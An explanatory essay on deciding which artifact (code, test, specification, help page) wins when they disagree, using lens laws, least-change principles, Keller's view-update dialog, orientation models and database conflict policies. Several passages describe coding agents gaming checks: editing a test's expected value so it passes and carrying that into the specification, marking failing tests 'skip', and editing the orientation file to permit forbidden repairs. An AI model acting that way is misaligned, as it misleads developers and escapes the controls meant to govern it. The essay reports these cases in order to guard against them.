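Suppose an agent changes the 60 in the test to 20 so that the test passes, and then uses put to bring the document into line. The document becomes (20, *e*), and the document, the test, the code and the help page all have 20. The agent has broken no law:

- Writing back an unedited test gives put(*w*, (*w*, *e*)) = (*w*, *e*), so GetPut holds.
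- Computing the test again after writing back gives get((*v*, *e*)) = *v*, so PutGet holds.
- Writing back *v* and then *v′* gives (*v′*, *e*), so PutPut holds.

The agent could also use get to recompute the test from the document. That would also be lawful, but it would restore the 60 and discard the edit.

Writing a test back into a specification can be legitimate. A product owner who finds the tests easier to read than the document might change the expected number on purpose and want the document updated to match. The put function returns the same document whether the change was legitimate or a trick, because its only inputs are the edited test and the old document. Pacheco and colleagues call frameworks like this state-based and contrast them with operation-based frameworks, which also use information about the edits themselves. For example, an operation-based framework can distinguish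 a line that somebody kept from an identical line that somebody deleted and retyped. It usually needs close integration with the editing software, whereas a state-based framework works with any editor. Even a complete list of edits would show only that somebody replaced 60 with 20, not whether that person was allowed to.

A developer can still use the lens laws to detect when a test is no longer just a view. Earlier, somebody added a line to the test giving Christmas presents a longer window. If the document has room for only one number, put cannot record the Christmas rule there, and the next test that get computes will lack it. This violates PutGet, so the developer knows that the test is now live. To restore the law, the developer would have to give the document a place for the Christmas rule.

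### Least change

If the laws allow several repairs, it seems natural to choose the one that changes the least. This idea goes back to an unpublished paper by Lambert Meertens. Cheney, Gibbons and colleagues examine how to make it precise, and whether it is a good idea, in *On principles of Least Change and Least Surprise for bidirectional transformations*.

Their most direct version uses a distance d between possible states of an artifact. The repair R→ is metric-least if no other state that agrees with *m* is closer to the old *n*:

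if R(*m*, *n′*), then d(*n*, *n′*) ≥ d(*n*, R→(*m*, *n*))

This implies the hippocratic property. If the artifacts already agree, leaving *n* alone is a change of distance 0, and no change is smaller. The requirement also rules out unnecessary changes. If the distance is the number of values changed, a repair that sets the limit and also changes the log format isn't metric-least, because setting the limit would have been enough.

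But the definition compares only repairs to the same artifact. In the shop example, the code repair and the document repair are each the smallest change to their own artifact that works. To choose between them by least change, a developer would need a common scale for changes to code and specifications. Cheney and colleagues warn, in a related discussion, that the distances on the two sides may not be on the same scale.

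The result then depends on the scale. Suppose all the files agreed in March, and the June commit changed twelve lines because the limit appeared in several calculations. The developer can edit one line of the test or undo the commit.

| What the developer counts | Edit the test | Undo the June commit | Smaller change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines edited today | 1 | 12 | Edit the test |
| Days by which the customers' actual window changes | 0 | 40 | Edit the test |
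| Expectations copied from the document that change | 1 | 0 | Undo the commit |
| Lines that afterwards differ from March | 13 | 0 | Undo the commit |

A one-line test edit beats a twelve-line code fix if we count edited lines, whether the test or the code is wrong. Counting edits from the March files reverses the result, but assumes those files were right. If the managers did shorten the window in June, the last row favours the wrong repair.

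Cheney and colleagues make the same point with two pots that may each contain a pebble. Artifact A records whether the first pot has a pebble, and artifact B records the contents of both pots. Suppose A shows a pebble in the first pot, but B shows one only in the second. A repair to B can add a pebble to the first pot, which changes one entry, or move the existing pebble there, which changes two. Adding is the smaller change if we count entries, but moving is smaller if pebbles are easy to move and hard to make. The size of a software change can similarly depend on the editing tool, since what takes one menu command in one editor may take many manual steps in another.

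The smallest repair may also be an evasion. In another of their examples, a design model marks some classes as "persistent", and every persistent class must have matching tests. A developer updates the tests for one such class because its methods now use a different type of number. The model should change to match, but a smaller edit removes the "persistent" mark, after which the class needs no matching tests and the artifacts agree. An agent that marks a failing test as "skip" does much the same thing. *READU* (2026), which describes a tool that finds and repairs inconsistencies between code and its documentation, reports two such repairs, in which the tool removed or weakened useful documentation.

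Several repairs may be equally small, so somebody still has to choose between them. Cheney and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large case. They say that an existing research tool that searches for the nearest agreeing state is impractical for anything beyond toy examples.

### Least surprise

Cheney and colleagues think the aim should be less ambitious. They imagine developers meeting to decide how to bring one artifact back into line. The developers might disagree about the best repair, but they would agree that some repairs are unreasonable, such as deleting a new section that has nothing to do with the conflict. They would also see that two changes of the same size can cause different amounts of disruption. Changing something its developers thought they understood is worse than changing a placeholder, and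 people mind changes to what they own more than changes to what they share. The principle should therefore exclude repairs that needlessly surprise people and leave the programmer to choose among the rest. In the 2015 version, they say explicitly that they aren't looking for a principle strong enough to determine a unique repair.

Their formal proposals limit how much a small change on one side can alter the other. Suppose Anne works on one artifact and Bob on another. Weak least surprise covers the case where the two artifacts agree, Anne makes a small change, and a repair updates Bob's artifact. Bob should see only a small change. Strong least surprise also covers the case where Bob has been editing in the meantime. His artifact may then need a large repair anyway, but whether Anne makes her small change first should have only a small effect on the result. One way to state the limit is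 Hölder continuity, with constants *C* and *α*:

d(R→(*m*, *n*), R→(*m′*, *n*)) ≤ *C* · d(*m*, *m′*)^*α*

In the shop example, suppose the distance is the difference in days. If the product owner changes the document from 60 to 59, the code repair produces 59 instead of 60. A one-day change in the document causes a one-day change in the code, so the condition holds with *C* = 1 and *α* = 1. The document repair meets it for the same reason. Least surprise, like the earlier laws, therefore gives no reason to prefer one repair over the other.

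The theory also offers a way to decide when a repair needs a person's attention. Cheney and colleagues describe a "tool that goes beep". Its developers identify regions where repairs are known to behave well and never lead outside the region. If the artifacts are still in the same region as when they last agreed, the tool repairs them quietly. Otherwise it beeps, and a person may have to confirm the repair or make it by hand. The shop might define a region of return windows from 14 to 90 days, within which a repair changes only a number. If the product owner set the window to 0 because the shop no longer accepts returns, the tool would beep, since 0 is outside the region and the code might have to lose its returns form, refund step and reminder emails.

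It wouldn't beep at 60 against 20, because both numbers lie inside the region. It would repair the document or the code without warning, depending on which direction somebody had set. The difference in days is a poor measure of surprise here. If the managers ordered the change, they would be surprised to find customers returning goods on day 50. If nobody ordered it, the product owner would be surprised to find 20 in the document. To avoid surprising people, an agent has to find out what they believe they decided.

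Cheney and colleagues suggest also measuring disruption to things other than the artifacts, mainly records that explain why two artifacts agree, such as links between their matching parts. If the June commit had included a link to a decision by the managers, setting the constant back to 60 would have changed one number and also broken that link. An agent could count the broken link as a large change, but only if somebody had recorded the link.

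### Prose and code

All of this assumes that somebody can tell whether *R* holds. That is easy for two numbers and manageable for code and tests, where Cheney and colleagues count a program as consistent with a test suite if it passes. But *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) points out that a passing test suite doesn't guarantee that the code agrees with its specification. Most specifications are also prose, and no program can reliably determine whether code accepts returns "within a reasonable time".

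A language model can give an opinion on whether a program matches its description, but *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models often reject correct programs. The study tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. The models had to judge from the description and the code, without running tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in one set of tasks and 58.5% in another. On the second set, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs when it gave only a yes or no, and 87.9% when it also had to explain its answer and fix any fault. Across the models, about half of the explanations for wrong rejections were broad claims of faulty logic, and another 14.1% relied on requirements that the description didn't contain.

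These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. This kind of mistake still matters, because a repair is hippocratic only if it can detect when the artifacts already agree. An agent that wrongly detects a conflict will change artifacts that were fine. GPT-4o was most likely to make this mistake when asked for a fix, and a developer who asks an agent to make the files agree is making roughly the same request.

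*READU* lists 14 false alarms in which the documentation was deliberately incomplete, such as an example or a partial list, and 18 in which the checker misread the code or the scope of a change. If the shop's help page says that customers can return "clothes and books, for example", code that also accepts toys doesn't contradict it.

Agreement between prose and code may also be better described as a matter of degree. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, wrote questions about what a program does and took the reference answers from its code. A language model then answered the questions using only the specification. They define fidelity as the fraction of the model's answers that match the reference answers. By revising the specification of a sample application called CardDemo, they raised fidelity from 0.59 to 0.89 on questions they hadn't used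 for the revisions. This repair isn't correct under the strict definition, since some answers still don't match, but it is clearly an improvement. Cheney and colleagues mention a looser version of the theory that allows it, in which a repair must never make agreement worse. However, because the reference answers come from the code, this method would count the shop's 60 as an error in the document.

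The theory also treats a repair as a function, which always gives the same output for the same input, but a coding agent may edit the code on one run and the document on the next. Both may also have changed by the time anyone compares them. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 developers who write specifications for coding agents. They described checking specifications against code mainly when they completed a change, and not continually afterwards.

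### Using the laws anyway

One response is to apply the theory only to the part of agreement that a program can compute. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a system in which each component has a specification that lists the other components it depends on. The system compares these lists with the code's imports, without calling a language model. If the code imports a component that its specification doesn't list, the check fails and blocks the change. The system doesn't try to interpret prose, so it can't determine whether a reworded guarantee in a specification is stricter or looser, and it treats every such change as potentially breaking.

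Even in this computable part, there is still a choice of which side to change. A developer can clear an undeclared dependency by removing the import from the code or by adding the dependency to the specification. The system can accept either change, because both make the list of declared dependencies match the code.

Developers can also use the laws to test an agent when nobody can compute the consistency relation. If a repair is correct, the artifacts agree after it, and if it is also hippocratic, running it again must change nothing:

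R→(*m*, R→(*m*, *n*)) = R→(*m*, *n*)

So a developer can ask an agent to bring the code into line with the document, and then give a fresh copy of the agent the same request. If the second agent makes more edits, either the first repair was incomplete or the second was unnecessary. History ignorance suggests another test. The developer changes the document, has the agent update the code, changes the document back, and has the agent update the code again. Any difference from the original code is something the agent lost or added.

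An agent that never edits anything would pass both tests, so the developer also has to check that it repairs a known conflict. Both tests start with an instruction about which artifact to change, and that instruction has to come from outside the laws. It can come from a dialog with the designer of a database view, as Arthur Keller proposed in the 1980s, or from what Stevens calls an orientation model, a record of which artifacts a repair may modify.

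## Naming the authoritative artifact before a conflict arises

Deciding which artifact a repair may change is easiest when people first set the artifacts up. A product owner who has just written "60 days" knows whether it is a rule for the developers or a note about what they built. Three months later, the owner may have forgotten or left. Database researchers worked on the same problem in the 1980s while looking for ways to let people edit views.

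### Two managers and one table

Suppose a company keeps a table with one row per employee. One column holds the employee's office, New York or San Francisco, and another holds "yes" or "no" for whether the employee plays on the company baseball team. The manager of the New York office uses a view that contains only the New York rows, and the manager of the baseball team uses one that contains only the "yes" rows. Each manager deletes Lee from their own view.

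A program can carry out either request by deleting Lee's row from the table or by changing the value that put Lee in the view. The table shows what the company's records would imply after each change.

| Who deletes Lee | If the program deletes the row | If the program changes the value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York manager | Lee has left the company | Lee has moved to San Francisco |
| Baseball manager | Lee has left the company | Lee has stopped playing baseball |

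Keller (1986), in *Choosing a View Update Translator by Dialog at View Definition Time*, uses a New York manager and a baseball manager to show that views with similar structures can need different rules. Deleting an employee from the New York manager's view should delete the employee's row, but deleting one from the baseball manager's view should only change the value that records team membership, since employees who leave the team keep their jobs.

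Choosing the smallest edit doesn't help here. Changing one value is a smaller edit than deleting a row, so a program that always made the smallest edit would be right about the baseball team but would record everyone who left the New York office as working in San Francisco. Keller had earlier listed every way to carry out a view update that meets five conditions, which exclude, among other things, unnecessary changes and repeated changes to the same row. Often more than one way met all five.

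Deleting an entry from a view can also mean that the underlying record should be updated. In a database exercise from Vanderbilt University (2017), a program should respond to a deletion from a shipper's view by filling in the shipping date. Deleting the shipment's record would also remove it from the view, but the company would lose its record of the order.

### Keller's dialog

Keller's solution is to question the database administrator, the person who defines the view, at the time of defining it. For deletions, the dialog goes like this:

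1. May people delete rows through this view? If not, the program will refuse all deletions, and the dialog ends.
2. The program checks whether a row could leave the view in any other way. If the view has no condition for choosing rows, or the condition uses only the key (the columns that identify a row, such as an employee number), a deletion in the view will delete the row in the table, and the dialog ends.
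3. Otherwise, should a deletion in the view delete the row in the table, or change it so that it no longer meets the view's condition? If it should delete the row, the dialog ends.
4. Which column should change? There may be several candidates, for example if the view contains only baseball players in New York.
5. Which value should the column get? The program asks this only if more than one value would take the row out of the view.

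For the baseball view, the administrator allows deletions and chooses to change the baseball column to "no", its only possible new value. For the New York view, the administrator allows deletions and chooses to delete the row. Keller suggests highlighting columns with only one possible new value, because the administrator is more likely to want those. But with just two offices, the office column also has only one possible new value, so the administrator still has to choose.

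The dialog for insertions deals with a related problem. If the baseball manager adds somebody who already works for the company, the program should change that person's "no" to "yes" instead of creating a second employee. It does this only if the administrator has allowed insertions to change existing rows.

The program stores the answers with the view and applies them to every later update without asking again. Keller also requires the rule to depend only on the contents of the database and the requested update. The rule could treat employees differently depending on whether their surnames began with A to L or M to Z, though this is implausible, but it could not vary with the phase of the moon. Coding agents may not meet this standard, because their choices can vary from run to run.

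The shop could have had a similar conversation in March, when a developer copied the number 60 from the requirements document into the test. The main question is whether anybody may change the returns policy by editing the test. If the product owner says no, an agent that changes the test's 60 to 20 has no right to carry the 20 back into the document. If the product owner says yes, the next question is who may do it. The answers settle which edits count as decisions about the policy, though they don't show whether a particular edit is honest.

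People who use database software still have to decide such questions. According to *Making View Update Strategies Programmable* (2018), no practical system fully supports view updating, because a requested change to a view can be translated into changes to the underlying tables in many incomparable ways, and it is hard to choose a suitable one automatically. One response is to let programmers write the rule for each view.

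### Refusing an update

Keller counts deliberately rejecting an update as one of the possible translations. Given any translator *T* and any condition *p* on the database and the request, there is another translator that applies *T* when *p* holds and rejects the request otherwise. The person or program that made the request must be told about the rejection.

Rejecting edits is useful when people have authority over only part of what they can see. In a draft of his thesis, Keller (1984) considers a view that shows each employee with their department and its manager. A department can have only one manager, so if someone changes the manager in one employee's row and the employee stays in the department, the program has to change the manager for everyone else there too. The person may have intended this, or may have thought the edit affected only one employee. The administrator can decide in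 advance to reject such edits, or the program can ask the person to confirm the wider change.

A refusal can also push people towards a clearer request. Rielau (2002), in *View updating in practice?*, a message to an online discussion, suggests forbidding the trainer of a team to delete members from the team view. The trainer would instead edit a team-membership column in the view. The trainer could still remove players, but nobody could mistake this for removing them from the company. Similarly, the shop could refuse policy changes made through the test and give managers an easy way to record their decisions in the requirements document. The managers who told a developer in the corridor about the new window might then have written it down.

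Refusing isn't enough when the conflict already exists. Keller's program can reject an edit and leave the database as it was, in a consistent state, but if an agent declines to choose between the shop's 60 and 20, the files still disagree. The refusal is only useful if the agent also escalates the conflict.

A stored rule also doesn't stop people from making the same change another way. Keller warns that a database still needs its own access controls, since trusting updates because they come through a view could leave a large loophole. Similarly, an agent that may not change the returns policy through the test can still change it in the requirements document if it has permission to edit that file.

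### More than two artifacts

Keller's rules connect a view to a database, but a software project has many artifacts, and several of them may be live. Stevens describes three problems that can arise in a network of artifacts even if a program can repair each pair correctly.

The rules for keeping artifacts consistent can contradict each other, in which case no edit to the artifacts will satisfy them all. Suppose a shop requires its code to apply the time window in the document, and its help page to show the same number of days as the code. Somebody then adds a rule that the help page must show five days fewer than the document, to allow for the post. Each rule can be satisfied alone, but the first two together require the help page to match the document, which contradicts the third, so the shop has to change one of the rules.

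The available repairs may never reach a state in which everything agrees, even if one exists. Suppose the warehouse's schedule requires the window to be a multiple of ten days, and the shop's receipts can only express it in whole weeks. One repair changes the code's limit to the nearest multiple of ten, and the other changes it to the nearest multiple of seven. A window of 70 days would satisfy both rules. But if the limit starts at 20, the weekly repair changes it to 21, the ten-day repair changes it back to 20, and the cycle repeats forever. This happens even though each repair is correct, leaves the code alone when its own rule holds, and makes the smallest possible change.

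There may also be several states in which everything agrees, so that the result depends on the order of the repairs. Suppose an agent has three repairs for the shop's original files:

- copy the document's number into the code;
- copy the code's number into the test;
- copy the test's number into the document.

If the agent makes these repairs in the order listed, it copies the document's 60 into the code, and all three files end with 60. If it starts by copying the code's 20 into the test, it then copies that 20 from the test into the document, and all three files end with 20. The repairs and their directions are the same in both cases.

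### Orientation models

Stevens (2020), in *Connecting software build with maintaining consistency between models*, proposes to record the necessary choices in an orientation model. It lists the project's artifacts and has three further parts:

- the artifacts that are authoritative for now, so the current repair may not change them;
- the relations that the repair has to restore;
- for each of those relations, a target, which is the one artifact that may change to restore it.

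Some artifacts, such as the published standard for a modelling language, are always authoritative, meaning that automated repairs may never change them. Others are authoritative for one repair and open to change in the next.

An orientation model has to meet two conditions. No target may be authoritative, because a repair changes its target and must leave authoritative artifacts alone. And the arrows from the other artifacts in each relation to its target must not form a cycle. The second condition rules out the three repairs above, which run from the document to the code, from the code to the test, and from the test back to the document.

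If the shop treats the requirements document as authoritative, its orientation model could look like this:

```
requirements document         →  test
requirements document + test  →  constant
constant                      →  help page
```

The arrows also determine the order of work. The agent changes the test to match the document, then sets the constant to match both, then reruns the script for the help page. Rerunning the script earlier would put the old 20 back on the page.

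If the managers really did shorten the window in June, and the constant is the only record of this, the shop needs a different model:

```
constant                          →  requirements document
requirements document + constant  →  test
constant                          →  help page
```

| Artifact | Number now | Result if the document is authoritative | Result if the constant is authoritative |
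| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements document | 60 | 60, protected | 20 |
| Test | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Constant | 20 | 60 | 20, protected |
| Help page | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The models show the choice before anybody edits a file, and they prevent an agent from combining parts of the two repairs, for example by putting 20 in the test and leaving 60 in the document. They don't establish which June history is true.

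The shop could also mark both the document and the constant as authoritative. Neither could then be changed to match the other, so the 60 and the 20 would remain until a person removed the mark from one of them. This is a way to require escalation when neither should automatically take precedence.

In Stevens's example, a project has a design model, code, tests and a safety record. The code must provide the classes in the design and pass the tests, and if the safety record marks the system as safety-critical, the tests must also exercise enough of the code. Stevens gives two orientation models for this project. In the first, only the code may change, so the tests are a standard that it must meet. In the second, the code follows the design and the tests follow the code, so when a developer asks for up-to-date tests, the system updates the code first. The tests work like Anscombe's shopper's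 list under the first model and like her detective's record under the second.

Stevens assigns one program, called a builder, to each artifact that may need repair. A builder can run a script, search for a solution or ask a person. For instance, the test's builder could replace the number and keep the line about Christmas presents that somebody added by hand. A builder may fail, because sometimes no version of the artifact satisfies everything that points to it.

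The builders read the orientation model from a file, and editing that file can trigger new repairs. An agent with write access to the file could therefore turn a forbidden repair into a permitted one. Stevens regards these choices as part of managing the project, since people shouldn't be able to cause undisciplined changes to each other's work. So agents should not have permission to edit the orientation model while carrying out the repairs it controls.

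### Systems that always repair in one direction

Most software projects already use a simple orientation model when they turn source code into a running program. As Stevens describes it, only developers modify the source files, and only the build system modifies the files generated from them. If a generated file disagrees with its source, the build system rebuilds the generated file. If two source files disagree, the build fails and a developer has to repair them by hand.

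Some tools for running software fix in advance which side changes when a live system differs from its specification. In Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, an operator might declare that the shop's website should run in three copies. A program called a controller keeps comparing this declaration with the copies actually running. If one crashes, the controller starts another rather than changing the declaration to two.

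Terraform sets up servers and networks from a written configuration, which it treats as authoritative. Before it acts, it can show the operator a plan of the changes that would make the real servers match the configuration. The operator can approve or reject the plan.

A fixed direction causes trouble when the declaration is out of date. Suppose an operator manually enlarges the shop's database server during a busy night and nobody updates the configuration. Terraform's next plan will include shrinking the server to its old size. Terraform is working as designed, but the newest decision exists only in the running system, much as the managers' decision may exist only in the shop's constant. An operator who reads the plan carefully can reject it and put the new size into the configuration, but approving it unread will undo the change.

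If somebody raises the number of copies of a program to ten in a running Kubernetes system but leaves three in the project's file, the next person to apply the file will bring the number back to three. A team that names an authoritative artifact therefore has to record new decisions there promptly. Anyone who makes an emergency change elsewhere needs to either make the same change in the file or note that the file temporarily doesn't apply.

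### Specifications written for coding agents

Spec-driven development applies the idea of a declared state to coding agents. The developer and the agent first write a specification, and the agent then writes code from it. GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro support this workflow. Kiro divides the specification into requirements, a design and a list of tasks, so its users may need to know which of these takes precedence, as well as whether the specification takes precedence over the code.

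A specification isn't authoritative just because it was written first. It is usually a text file in the project that both the developer and the agent can edit, unless somebody has restricted its permissions. After a few weeks of direct changes to the code, the specification may be older and less accurate than the code.

A tool enforces a direction only if it rejects edits that go the other way. Grabowski's import check enforces only agreement, since a developer can pass it by editing either side. To protect the requirements document, the shop could require the product owner's approval for every change to it. Many code-hosting services support such a rule for selected files. An agent could still propose writing 20 in the document, but the change would take effect only if the product owner approved it.

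This protects the document from unapproved edits but doesn't keep it current. If the managers decide on 20 days and nobody proposes the edit, the document will be wrong, and correcting it will still require approval. A one-sentence precedence rule in an agent's instruction file has the same weakness, and it works only if the agent follows it.

### How benchmark builders assign authority

People who build benchmarks for coding agents have to decide in advance which artifact is authoritative, because a conflict between a specification and its tests would make the scores meaningless. SpecGuard uses the task description as the authority, while TestSuiteBench uses the original program. Two other benchmarks from 2026 derive their specifications from tests, the reverse of what the shop did in March.

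In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) ask agents to build 186 complete programs from written specifications. For each task, a software engineer and a language model write new tests for the important behaviour of an existing program. They then write the specification, which has to cover everything the tests require and leave other choices to the agent.

Neither the tests nor the specification always takes precedence while the task is being built. If a test depends on a choice that the specification leaves open, the builders either add the choice to the specification or relax the test to accept any reasonable answer. One automated reviewer compares the tests with the original program without seeing the specification. Another compares the specification with the tests without seeing the program. This makes it harder for a reviewer to fill a gap in one artifact with knowledge from another.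 Agents then attempt the task, and a reviewer examines their failures for faults that the earlier checks missed.

The builders can change the specification while they work on the task, but once the task is finished, they treat it as authoritative when judging an agent's program. An agent must build a program that satisfies the specification without seeing the tests. If the program fails a test for behaviour that the specification doesn't require, Ding and colleagues count this as a defect in the task.

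This process left few apparent defects. Ding and colleagues had a model examine every failure in 744 attempts by four models. In 29 attempts (3.9%), it attributed at least one failure to the task. Ignoring those failures would have made 16 unsuccessful attempts successful. The count is approximate because the judging model can miss a requirement that follows from several parts of a long specification.

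In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) give the existing tests more authority. Their benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. For each request, a model writes a specification from the tests the projects' developers added, rather than from their code, with help from commit messages and bug reports.

Models from three different families then compare the specification with the hidden tests. Where the two disagree, the specification is revised until all three models accept the same version. The developers' own code must also pass every hidden test. Two models, working without the tests, could solve 78% of the specifications between them. The researchers checked the remaining specifications for missing requirements, and either rewrote each one or kept it as difficult but fair.

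Writing a specification from tests makes the two agree, but it also copies any mistakes in the tests. If a developer had accidentally typed 20 into a returns test and written code to match, the resulting specification would require 20 days. The reviewers could accept it, and the developer's code would pass. This may not matter much for a benchmark, since the task is still fair to the agent, but it would be serious for a shop, because its specification is meant to record what the managers want.

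Cuadron and Gupta also measured what happens when nobody checks the code before building on it. Each request in a chain starts from the code the agent left after the previous one, and the agent never learns whether that code passed the hidden tests. The ten models completed 66 to 84% of individual requests, but on average only 51% of whole chains. A request that started from a broken version failed about twice as often as one that started from a clean version, and only 14 to 33% of failing tests passed again later in the chain.

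These results are a reason not to let the code become authoritative by default. The 20 that an agent finds in the shop's code may be a manager's decision or an earlier agent's unnoticed mistake. If the agent updates the document to match, the next agent will find 20 in both places and have less reason to question it.

### Authority by subject and period

A common objection is that large organisations never have one source of truth. Stevens gives reasons to take it seriously. Different teams own different data, which the law or the organisation's own rules sometimes keep apart. Older systems may be impossible to convert to a common format. People may also need stricter agreement at some times than at others. An organisation could in theory combine everything into one central model and treat each artifact as a view of it, but Stevens argues that a network of separate artifacts is more practical.

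The objection counts against choosing one artifact to win every dispute, but not against choosing one for each subject. A participant in *Jan's well-defined view updates definition* (2003), an online discussion of databases, applies this idea to a view that contains only the sales department. An employee who disappears from the view may have moved to marketing or left the company, and the view looks the same in either case. The participant argues that the sales user can only tell the database that the employee is no longer in sales. Only the user of the marketing view has the authority to record that the employee has joined marketing.

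Authority can also change with time. Suppose the shop's managers had ordered a trial of a shorter window for June. The shop could have written down the following:

| Subject | Authoritative artifact | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns window in normal times | Requirements document | Until the product owner changes it |
| Returns window during the trial | Constant in the code | 1 to 30 June |
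| Shortest returns window allowed | Legal department's policy | Until the legal department replaces it |
| Number of returns per week | Warehouse records | Always |

An agent that found the mismatch on 10 June would leave the constant at 20 and the document unchanged. On 5 July, with the trial over, the agent could set the constant back to 60. This would be the wrong repair if the managers had extended the trial without updating the table, so the table needs an owner, as the requirements document does. But the agent could at least cite the entry it relied on, and the managers would know what to correct.

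Dividing authority by subject doesn't remove every conflict. If the legal department's policy requires at least 30 days, the trial's 20 days violate it, even though the managers had authority over the trial and recorded it properly. The shop could add a rule that legal requirements override trials. Without that rule, the agent should report the conflict, because neither the managers nor the legal department has given it permission to overrule the other.

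Nobody will keep such a table for every value in a project. Keller thought his questions were most worth asking about views that people define once and use many times, because each answer then applies to many updates. The returns window is a good candidate for the same reason. It appears in four artifacts, several people have reasons to change it, and a wrong repair affects every customer who tries to return something.

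## Choosing when no authority was named: rules from databases

Large databases often keep copies of the same data, called replicas, on several machines so that the service keeps running if one machine fails. If two people change the same record on different replicas before the machines have exchanged updates, the replicas disagree. Nobody could settle thousands of these conflicts by hand, so database designers use fixed rules, called conflict policies, to decide which of two conflicting values to keep. An agent that finds the shop's 60 and 20, and no record of which artifact is authoritative, could borrow one of these rules.

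Most conflict policies aim for convergence, meaning that every replica ends up with the same value. *Conflict Resolution Concepts and Architecture*, from the manual for an older version of Oracle's database, states this goal and advises designers to avoid conflicts where they can, for example by letting only one site change a given record. That amounts to naming an authority in advance, and the policies are for data where nobody has done so.

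### The latest write wins

The simplest policy keeps the most recent value. In Oracle's example, a customer in Phoenix gives a local salesperson her new address, then realises she got the postal code wrong. She can't reach the salesperson again, so she calls headquarters in New York with the right code. The network between the offices goes down, and when it comes back the database finds two versions of the address. It compares the times and keeps the later version, which is correct because the customer made the second call to fix the mistake in the first.

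In the shop example, the value of 60 in the document dates from March and the constant's value of 20 dates from June, so choosing the newer value gives 20. That is right if the managers shortened the window, but wrong if a developer mistyped the number. The dates show that somebody wrote the 20 later, but not that they meant it to replace the 60.

Dates can mislead when they cover more than the disputed value. Oracle's *Automatic Conflict Detection and Resolution*, the current documentation for software that copies changes between databases, gives an example where each employee's row has a single timestamp. One database changes Scott's office from 1080 to 1103, and slightly later another changes his job title. The row with the new title wins, so Scott's office goes back to 1080, although nobody disagreed about the office. An administrator can prevent this by putting the two columns in separate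 groups, each with its own timestamp.

An agent that compares the dates of whole files makes the same mistake. If the product owner corrects a spelling error in the requirements document in July, the document becomes the newest file, and choosing the most recent value now gives 60. The agent needs the date the number last changed, which is usually in the version history.

Settling related values by separate rules can also leave them inconsistent. Oracle warns that if one rule settles the postal code and another settles the city, the database may combine the postal code of one address with the city of the other. Suppose the shop's June commit also moved a reminder email from day 50 to day 15. If an agent restored the 60-day window but left the email at day 15, the shop would remind customers of a deadline 45 days away.

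### Outdated copies and real conflicts

Two different values don't always conflict, because one may be an old copy that a machine hasn't updated yet. All Things Distributed's *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007), a paper by the engineers who built Dynamo, describes how Amazon's storage system for services such as shopping carts can distinguish these cases without comparing times. A program that changes a record must specify which version it started from. Each version carries a vector clock, a list showing how many changes each machine had made to the record by then. If none of the counts in one version's clock is higher than the matching count in another's, the first version is an ancestor of the second, and the system can discard it. If neither version is an ancestor of the other, they conflict.

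The table follows the paper's example, with machines X, Y and Z.

| Version | Made from | Machine | Vector clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | X | X: 1 |
| 2 | Version 1 | X | X: 2 |
| 3 | Version 2 | Y | X: 2, Y: 1 |
| 4 | Version 2 | Z | X: 2, Z: 1 |
| 5 | Versions 3 and 4 | X | X: 3, Y: 1, Z: 1 |

Version 2 replaces version 1. Versions 3 and 4 conflict because each changes version 2 without including the other's change. Dynamo keeps both until a program reads them and writes version 5, which replaces both.

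The shop has no equivalent record. If the June commit message had been "replaces the 60 days in the requirements document", an agent could treat the 60 as an old value that nobody had updated. Without a reason in the commit, the agent can't tell whether the developer had seen the document. Even a vector clock wouldn't show whether the change was deliberate, because a developer who mistyped the number with the document open would produce the same clock as one who changed it on purpose.

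Conflicting versions were rare in Dynamo. Over 24 hours, 99.94% of the shopping cart service's requests found exactly one version. All Things Distributed attributes increases in conflicting versions to many simultaneous writers, usually automated programs and rarely people. Conflicts might similarly increase in a project where several agents edit the same files at once.

### One source takes priority

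An administrator can also rank the sources instead of comparing dates. Oracle's *Configure Conflict Resolution* presents this as a business decision about whether the latest change or a particular site should take precedence. In an example from the company's older manual, headquarters in New York outranks a sales office in Houston because headquarters is more likely to know how much credit a customer can have. If the shop ranks its requirements document above its code, the answer is 60.

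Bleiholder and Naumann (2006), in *Conflict Handling Strategies in an Integrated Information System*, call this strategy "Trust your friends". Somebody decides once which source to trust, and the system then takes every value from it, whether or not the sources conflict. This is fast, but it ignores information that could have helped.

Oracle describes a case where ranking goes wrong. Sites A, B and C have priorities of 30, 25 and 10, and all start with the value 2.

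1. Site A changes the value to 5 and sends the change to site B. Site C is offline and misses it.
2. Site C comes back, still with 2. Site B changes its 5 to 7 and sends the 7 to both other sites, so all three now have 7.
3. Site A's delayed 5 finally reaches site C. Site A outranks site C, so site C replaces the 7 with the 5.

Sites A and B now have 7, and site C has the outdated 5. Whoever entered the 7 at site B was changing the 5, but the ranking doesn't take that into account. Giving the document priority would be the same mistake in the shop if the managers had decided to change the 60 to 20 and had a developer put the new number in the code.

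An administrator can also rank values by their status. For example, once an order has shipped, Oracle's database can discard later changes from the order entry department. The shop could rank its decisions as proposed, approved or released, so that an approved 60 would override a 20 that somebody was only trying out. This would work only if somebody had recorded the status of each number.

### Votes and averages

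Taking the majority value, which Bleiholder and Naumann call "Cry with the wolves", needs a tie-breaker in the shop, because two artifacts have 60 and two have 20. A random choice would do, and they defend it as reasonable when there is no other basis for choosing.

But a tie-breaker wouldn't fix the count. According to lecture slides by Koop (2023), majority voting assumes that the sources report their values independently and that each is right more often than chance. The shop's artifacts aren't independent, because on each side, one is a copy of the other.

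Suppose anyone who writes down the window gets it wrong one time in ten. If the test's author had asked the managers independently, the document and the test would both be wrong only 1% of the time. Because the author copied the document instead, both are wrong about 10% of the time, and the test adds almost no evidence. Copies are also easy to make. If the script produced the help page in 20 languages, the code's side would win by 21 to 2 without anyone making a new decision. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, examines the role of this kind of dependence between sources.

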